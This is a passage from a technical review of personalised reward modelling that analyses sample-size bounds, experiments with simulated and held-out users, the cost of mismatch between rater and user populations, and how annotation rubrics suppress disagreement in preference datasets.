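The value of r in training should match the conditions in which the model will work. If the service will ask newcomers five questions, each rater should supply five answers for adaptation. The rule then gives five scored answers per rater, so 10,000 comparisons cover 1,000 raters, with a bound of 0.018. This assumes the same V_b, which would probably be larger when the weights are fitted to so few answers.

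Each rater gives 40 answers, 30 for adaptation and 10 for scoring. That is well above K or k + 2 for a model with a few prototypes or features, so their answers can help estimate the shared parameters. But 40 is well below D for any modern representation, so a model that gives each person a free ideal point would learn nothing about the shared distance unless the items had a simpler structure.

The bound changes little between 5 and 30 scored answers per user, so a developer can choose within that range on other grounds. A developer who worries about uncommon tastes should stay near the lower end, where the same budget covers more people. Even then, if only one rater in 285 cares about formality, the data provide little evidence about that preference, and the diversity constant ν̃ would be about 1/285.

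## Tests on held-out users, and users unlike the raters

With the number of raters that most researchers can afford, the bounds for new users guarantee almost nothing, so experiments have to test whether a few answers from a new user are enough to learn their preferences. Barreto et al. and Chen et al. both trained models on one group of users and tested them on another. Most of these users were artificial. The texts and images came from real datasets, but the experimenters wrote the rule that determined each user's preferences.

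### Users built from 13 text features

Barreto and colleagues took about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with two replies, and replaced the original judgements with those of simulated users. They computed 13 features of every reply, such as its length, average word length, share of adjectives, and share of words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user likes each feature with probability p (0.7 in the standard set-up) and otherwise dislikes it. The user adds up the liked features, subtracts the disliked ones and always picks the reply with the higher total.

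The model learns 32 features from the answers of 60 raters, without being given these 13. Training used 192,000 answers, or about 3,200 per rater, far more than most real people would give. Then 500 new users each answered r comparisons, and Barreto and colleagues fitted 32 weights for each user, keeping the features fixed. The margins in the table are 99% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Comparisons from each newcomer, r | Accuracy on new pairs | Margin |
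|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | ±2.2 |
| 3 | 57.5% | ±1.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | ±0.6 |
| 10 | 70.5% | ±1.8 |
| 30 | 76.6% | ±7.9 |
| 50 | 77.7% | ±3.3 |
| 70 | 78.4% | ±2.2 |
| 90 | 79.0% | ±1.7 |

A pooled model was right 62.6% of the time without using any answers from the new users. Personalising with five answers or fewer made predictions less accurate than this, because five answers are too few to determine 32 weights. A learner that started from the raters' average weights and moved away from them only gradually might avoid this loss.

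The result for 30 answers is much less certain than the others. Its interval is 69% to 84%, so these runs don't establish that 30 answers are better than 10. All 500 newcomers seem to have judged the same r pairs in each run. If so, an uninformative draw would have lowered accuracy for everyone.

These users always answer according to their true preferences, so a predictor that had those preferences would make no errors. The 21% error that remains after 90 answers must therefore come from model misfit or imperfect learning. Accuracy rises by only 1.3 points between 50 and 90 answers, which suggests that most of the remaining error comes from the learned features rather than the newcomers' weights.

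On average, at most one newcomer in twenty had exactly the same tastes as any of the 60 raters, because two random users agree on all 13 features with probability (0.7² + 0.3²)¹³, or about 0.0008. But each feature almost certainly had raters who liked it and raters who disliked it, so only the newcomers' combinations of tastes were new.

### More raters or more data?

Barreto and colleagues also varied the number of raters from 20 to 100. Accuracy on newcomers rose with the number of raters, while accuracy on the raters themselves tended to fall. They attribute the fall to the same model having to solve another prediction problem for each added rater. The rise agrees with their variance bound.

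It doesn't settle how to spend a fixed budget, though. Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, to give every rater about the same number of comparisons. The model with 100 raters therefore had five times as many answers and training steps as the model with 20. Its advantage could come from the extra people, answers or training.

The missing comparison is between the 100 raters and 20 raters who each give five times as many answers. In this population one set of features suits everybody, the situation Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse. According to their bound, training on the 20 raters should work about as well as training on the 100, provided the 20 raters' tastes cover all 13 features well enough. According to the variance bound, it should work less well. With simulated users, the experiment would need only computing time.

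At p = 0.5 every taste is as common as its opposite, so half the population prefers each reply in every pair and no pooled model can be right more than half the time. As p moved towards 1, users agreed more and the pooled model improved. The personalised model's accuracy hardly changed with p, as long as it had at least 32 features.

### Other ways to use ten answers

Barreto and colleagues gave several other methods ten answers from each newcomer. One method fitted new weights to the pooled model's features and reached 62.9%, no better than the pooled model itself. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture how users differ.

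That may be right, but the models also differ in their number of features. The pooled model, which did worse, has 1,024 and the personalised one has 32, so the pooled model had to fit 32 times as many weights to the same ten answers. Testing a pooled model with a 32-feature final layer would have separated the two explanations.

A non-linear method based on the work of Park and colleagues reached 55.4% with three hidden layers and 52.4% with five. With 100 answers per newcomer, these figures rose only to 57.1% and 56.2%. Barreto and colleagues suspect that it has too many parameters to fit. However, Park and colleagues designed their method to learn the weights of all users together, not to add newcomers later.

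Barreto and colleagues also put the ten answers into the prompts of two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next choice. Both were right about half the time. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 62.0% with the ten examples and 63.4% without them, so the examples did not appear to help there either. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

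Barreto and colleagues also had each newcomer give 30 answers, then used the personalised model to choose among up to 40 replies per prompt. Newcomers preferred its choices to the pooled model's, and the advantage grew with the number of replies. These replies came from different language models than the training replies, so the result is some evidence that the learned features still work when the items change.

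### Reward models in place of people

Barreto and colleagues ran a test without hand-written features, using eight public reward models as the users. They trained on answers from seven and adapted to the eighth using 50 comparisons, repeating this until each reward model had been the new user. They ran the same test with ten reward models on another dataset, PersonalLLM. In most cases the personalised model matched the pooled one or did significantly better.

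They first discarded every pair on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority. On the remaining pairs, a single rule that ignores the user can agree with at most five of the eight models, so its average accuracy can't exceed 62.5%. With ten models the limit is 70%. The filter removed the pairs where personalisation could help least, so the results don't show how much it would help on an ordinary mixture of pairs.

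The new users may also have been similar to the raters. Six of the eight reward models come in same-publisher pairs, so a new user was often closely related to one of the raters.

All of these reward models were trained on human comparisons, and each one represents an average over many people. Barreto and colleagues expect personalisation to help more with individual people than with these averages. They could well be right that individuals disagree with one another more than the reward models do. But individuals also make mistakes and contradict themselves, while a reward model always ranks the same pair the same way.

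Barreto and colleagues note that two other methods from 2025, LoRe by Bose and colleagues and PReF by Shenfeld and colleagues, have nearly the same architecture. The PReF study includes a small experiment with human users. PReF selects informative questions for each newcomer instead of drawing pairs at random, which could reduce the number of answers needed. Chen and colleagues' theorem for newcomers doesn't cover this selection, because the proof relies on random pairs.

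### Two tastes in Reddit summaries

Chen and colleagues tested newcomers on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The seen users were the ten workers who had given the most comparisons, which Li and colleagues had already relabelled by summary length. The newcomers were the 31 other workers with at least 100 usable comparisons. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of these workers to the group that likes long summaries and the rest to the group that likes short ones, then relabelled their comparisons to match.

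Their best model, which had two prototypes, scored 91.6% on new users after ten comparisons from each, close to its 92.8% on seen users. The personalised method of Li and colleagues scored 91% on seen users but only about 55% on new users.

Most of that 36-point gap comes from how the two methods treat a newcomer. Li and colleagues' method uses one generic setting for everyone it hasn't seen, so the ten answers don't affect its predictions. An ordinary model without personalisation also scored 55%. That is low for this population, because a rule that always picks the longer summary would be right for about 70% of the newcomers, and so would score about 70% if each newcomer counts equally.

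The task is also an easy test of adaptation. With two prototypes, there is only one number to fit for each newcomer, and because these users never pick the wrong length, a single answer reveals which group a newcomer belongs to. Chen and colleagues' model was already ahead of its rivals with two answers per newcomer. Even if users picked the wrong length 10% of the time, a majority of ten answers would still identify the right group about 99.8% of the time.

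Chen and colleagues tried two designs. In one, each user has an ideal point, as in their theorems. In the other, the user's taste also depends on the prompt. Each prototype is a function that turns the prompt into a direction, and a reply scores well if its representation points in a similar direction. They trained each design with the underlying language model frozen and also with it adjustable.

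| Design | Seen users | Newcomers, r = 10 | Newcomers, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal points, frozen | 52.9% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| Ideal points, adjustable | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.4% |
| Prompt-dependent, frozen | 79.5% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Prompt-dependent, adjustable | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The adjustable ideal-point model, the closer of the two strong models to the theorem, lost more than 16 points on newcomers. Using ten times as many answers from each newcomer recovered only one of those points. If ten seen users were too few to learn the shared parameters, we would expect an error that doesn't shrink with r. But the prompt-dependent model learned from the same ten users and didn't have this problem, so the cause may instead be how the ideal-point model fits its weights.

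Chen and colleagues made a larger artificial population from Anthropic's Persona dataset, a collection of statements that people with particular personalities would agree or disagree with. Each simulated user had one personality, such as an interest in art or in mathematics, and accepted or rejected statements based on it. New users had to give more answers when the model had more prototypes, which is consistent with the adaptation term in the theorem. Each personality had 10,000 users with identical tastes, so a test with four personalities contained only four kinds of user.

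Constructed users can show whether a method finds a shared structure that the experimenters know is there, but they can't show whether real tastes have such a structure. Each new user in the Reddit test had one of two tastes already seen in training, which makes that test much easier than the one with 13 features.

Chen and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a June 2024 test on a trimmed set of Reddit comparisons. Their ideal-point model scored between 59.3% and 59.7% on seen users, whether it had one, five or ten prototypes. On new users, it scored between 59.2% and 59.5% using the seen users' average weights, with no adaptation. Extra prototypes made practically no difference here, whereas a second prototype raised accuracy for seen users by almost 30 points on the relabelled data. Users may disagree little in the trimmed data, or the small model may have missed their disagreements.

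### What a different population can cost

All these tests draw the new users from the same population as the raters, or give them the same tastes. A real service may hire raters in one country and have customers in another. How much worse can its predictions be for the customers than for the raters?

Call two users the same type if they see the same kinds of pairs and answer them with the same probabilities. Let P(u) be the share of type u in the population that supplied the raters, and P′(u) its share among the people the service will have. Let a(u) be the model's expected loss for type u, after adaptation if there is any. The model's risk in the two populations is

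$$L=\sum_u P(u)\,a(u),\qquad L'=\sum_u P'(u)\,a(u).$$

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does every a(u). The largest possible increase in risk comes from a loss of 1 for every type that has become more common and 0 for every type that has become rarer. Therefore

$$L'-L=\sum_u\big(P'(u)-P(u)\big)\,a(u)\;\le\sum_{u:\,P'(u)>P(u)}\big(P'(u)-P(u)\big)=\mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

The last quantity is the total variation distance, which equals half the sum of |P′(u) − P(u)| over all u. It is also the most that any group's share can differ between the two populations. Swapping P and P′ gives the same limit on how far the risk can fall.

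Suppose 10% of a service's users belong to a group that supplied no raters, and the other 90% resemble the raters. The distance is then 0.1, so the risk can rise by at most 0.1. It rises by that much if the model makes no errors for the raters' population and is always wrong for the missing group. If the model instead has a 10% error rate for users like the raters and guesses for the missing group, its error rate for that group is 50%, but the overall error rises only from 0.10 to 0.14.

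An excess-risk bound needs a larger correction because the comparator also changes. If the learner's excess risk is at most ε in the raters' population, it is at most ε + 2TV(P, P′) in the new one. One TV term covers a rise in the learner's risk, and the other covers the chance that the best model for the new population has lower risk there than in the raters' population. If the populations differ only because 10% of the new users are missing from the raters' population, the bound falls to 0.9ε + 0.1. Adding raters from the old population shrinks ε but doesn't reduce the other term in either bound.

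If a group is rare among the raters, the developer can give its answers more weight, though this can't help a group with no raters at all. Suppose a group makes up 1% of 1,000 raters and 10% of the service's users. Its ten raters then each get a weight of 10, and the other 990 each get about 0.91. This corrects the average, but the uneven weights make it about as variable as an average over 550 equally weighted raters.

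The developer also has to know which groups matter. Raters can match the customers in age and country and still have very different tastes.

The distance can also be large when the risk hardly changes. Suppose the raters pick their preferred length 90% of the time and the new users pick theirs 89% of the time. By the definition above, none of the new users has the same type as any rater, so the distance is 1. Yet the error of a model that predicts each person's preferred length would rise only from 10% to 11%.

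### Changing the proportions

Barreto and colleagues tested such a mismatch with their 13 text features. The 500 newcomers always came from a population with p = 0.65, while the 60 raters came from populations with other values of p. Each newcomer gave 30 comparisons. The mismatch lowered accuracy for both the pooled and the personalised model, but the pooled model's accuracy dropped much more, and it fell further as the raters' p approached 0.5.

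The total variation distance doesn't predict this pattern. It is 0.43 between populations with p = 0.65 and p = 0.5, and 0.84 between p = 0.65 and p = 0.9375, the most uniform population that Barreto and colleagues describe. But raters with p = 0.5 split evenly on every pair, so a pooled model learns nothing useful from them. A pooled model trained on raters with p = 0.9375 learns to favour more of every feature, which also suits the average newcomer with p = 0.65.

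A rater population with p = 0.5 helps the personalised model. For these users, the diversity constant of Tripuraneni and colleagues is proportional to 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.23 at p = 0.9375. The model can learn which features matter from raters who disagree about everything, then learn which of those features a newcomer likes from the newcomer's own 30 answers. This probably explains why the personalised model's losses did not grow as the raters' p approached 0.5.

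The experiment changed how common each taste was but did not remove any. This is a fairly mild mismatch for a personalised model, because it could still learn every feature from at least some raters.

### Tastes outside the mixture

A model may be unable to adapt to a new user whose taste is missing from the raters' population, as Chen and colleagues concede for ideal points outside the prototypes' mixtures. Suppose the only feature is length, and the two prototypes have ideal lengths of 200 and 400 words. A new user who likes replies of about 50 words picks a 60-word reply over a 190-word one. Every mixture of the prototypes has an ideal length between 200 and 400 words, so the model predicts the 190-word reply whatever the weights are, no matter how many more answers the user gives.

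LoRe has a similar restriction because its user weights are also non-negative and sum to one. The reward-feature model allows negative weights, so it can serve a newcomer who dislikes what every rater liked, but not one who cares only about formality if formality isn't among its features.

So a missing group harms a prototype model more than a model with free weights when the group only reverses or exaggerates a familiar taste. When the group cares about something new, both models need new raters or new shared parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this to future work.

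### When a rubric hides disagreement

Datasets can also misrepresent users who did supply answers. Chen and colleagues found 12,487 pairs that more than one person had judged in the training set of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images. People disagreed on only 701 of these pairs, an agreement rate of 94.4%.

If two random people judge each pair, the 5.6% disagreement rate limits how much personalisation could improve accuracy. When a share z of people prefer the first image, two people disagree with probability 2z(1 − z), and the best user-blind rule is wrong with probability min(z, 1 − z). This error probability is at least half the disagreement probability and at most equal to it. A perfect user-blind model would therefore be wrong on between 2.8% and 5.6% of choices, and information about individual users could improve accuracy by at most that much.

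The models that Chen and colleagues tested on Pick-a-Pic were correct about 70% of the time. Unless the pairs with several judges are unusually easy, most of the error must come from something other than disagreement between users. This fits their finding that one prototype was enough to match or beat earlier models on this dataset.

None of the 1,261 validation pairs or 1,453 test pairs showed any disagreement. At the training set's rate, about 82 of the test pairs would have. The validation and test sets must therefore differ from the training set in some way, and a personalised model has no advantage on their pairs.

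Chen and colleagues blame the collection process. The Pick-a-Pic annotators had a rubric, a list of criteria such as how well an image matches its prompt. People who apply the same criteria tend to give the same answer, even if they would choose differently for themselves. Workers on the Reddit dataset also had a rubric, and the researchers kept only those who agreed often enough with the researchers' own preferred answers. A small number of those workers produced most of the comparisons. ImageReward, another image dataset, used agreement with researchers as a hiring criterion.

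The explanation is plausible, but we would need to compare people with and without the rubric to know how much of the agreement it causes. To study stronger disagreement, Chen and colleagues made an artificial version of Pick-a-Pic in which half the users prefer images with a warm tint and half prefer a cold one. When one image in every pair was tinted, the personalised model was right 95.2% of the time and a pooled model 75.4%. This test included only users seen in training, although the dataset also sets some users aside as newcomers.

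Screening changes who the raters are, so the total variation bound applies. If a fifth of the population disagrees with the researchers and fails the screening, the distance between the raters and the population is 0.2. A rubric instead changes the raters' answers, which violates the bound's assumption that each user's data stay the same.

Suppose a rubric tells everyone in the toy population to pick the more complete reply, which is always the longer one. They follow it 90% of the time, whether they like longer or shorter replies. The rule "everyone picks the longer reply" then has an error of 10% and a between-user variance of zero, so a developer would conclude that a few raters are enough and that personalisation is pointless. When the same people later choose for themselves, the rule is wrong half the time.
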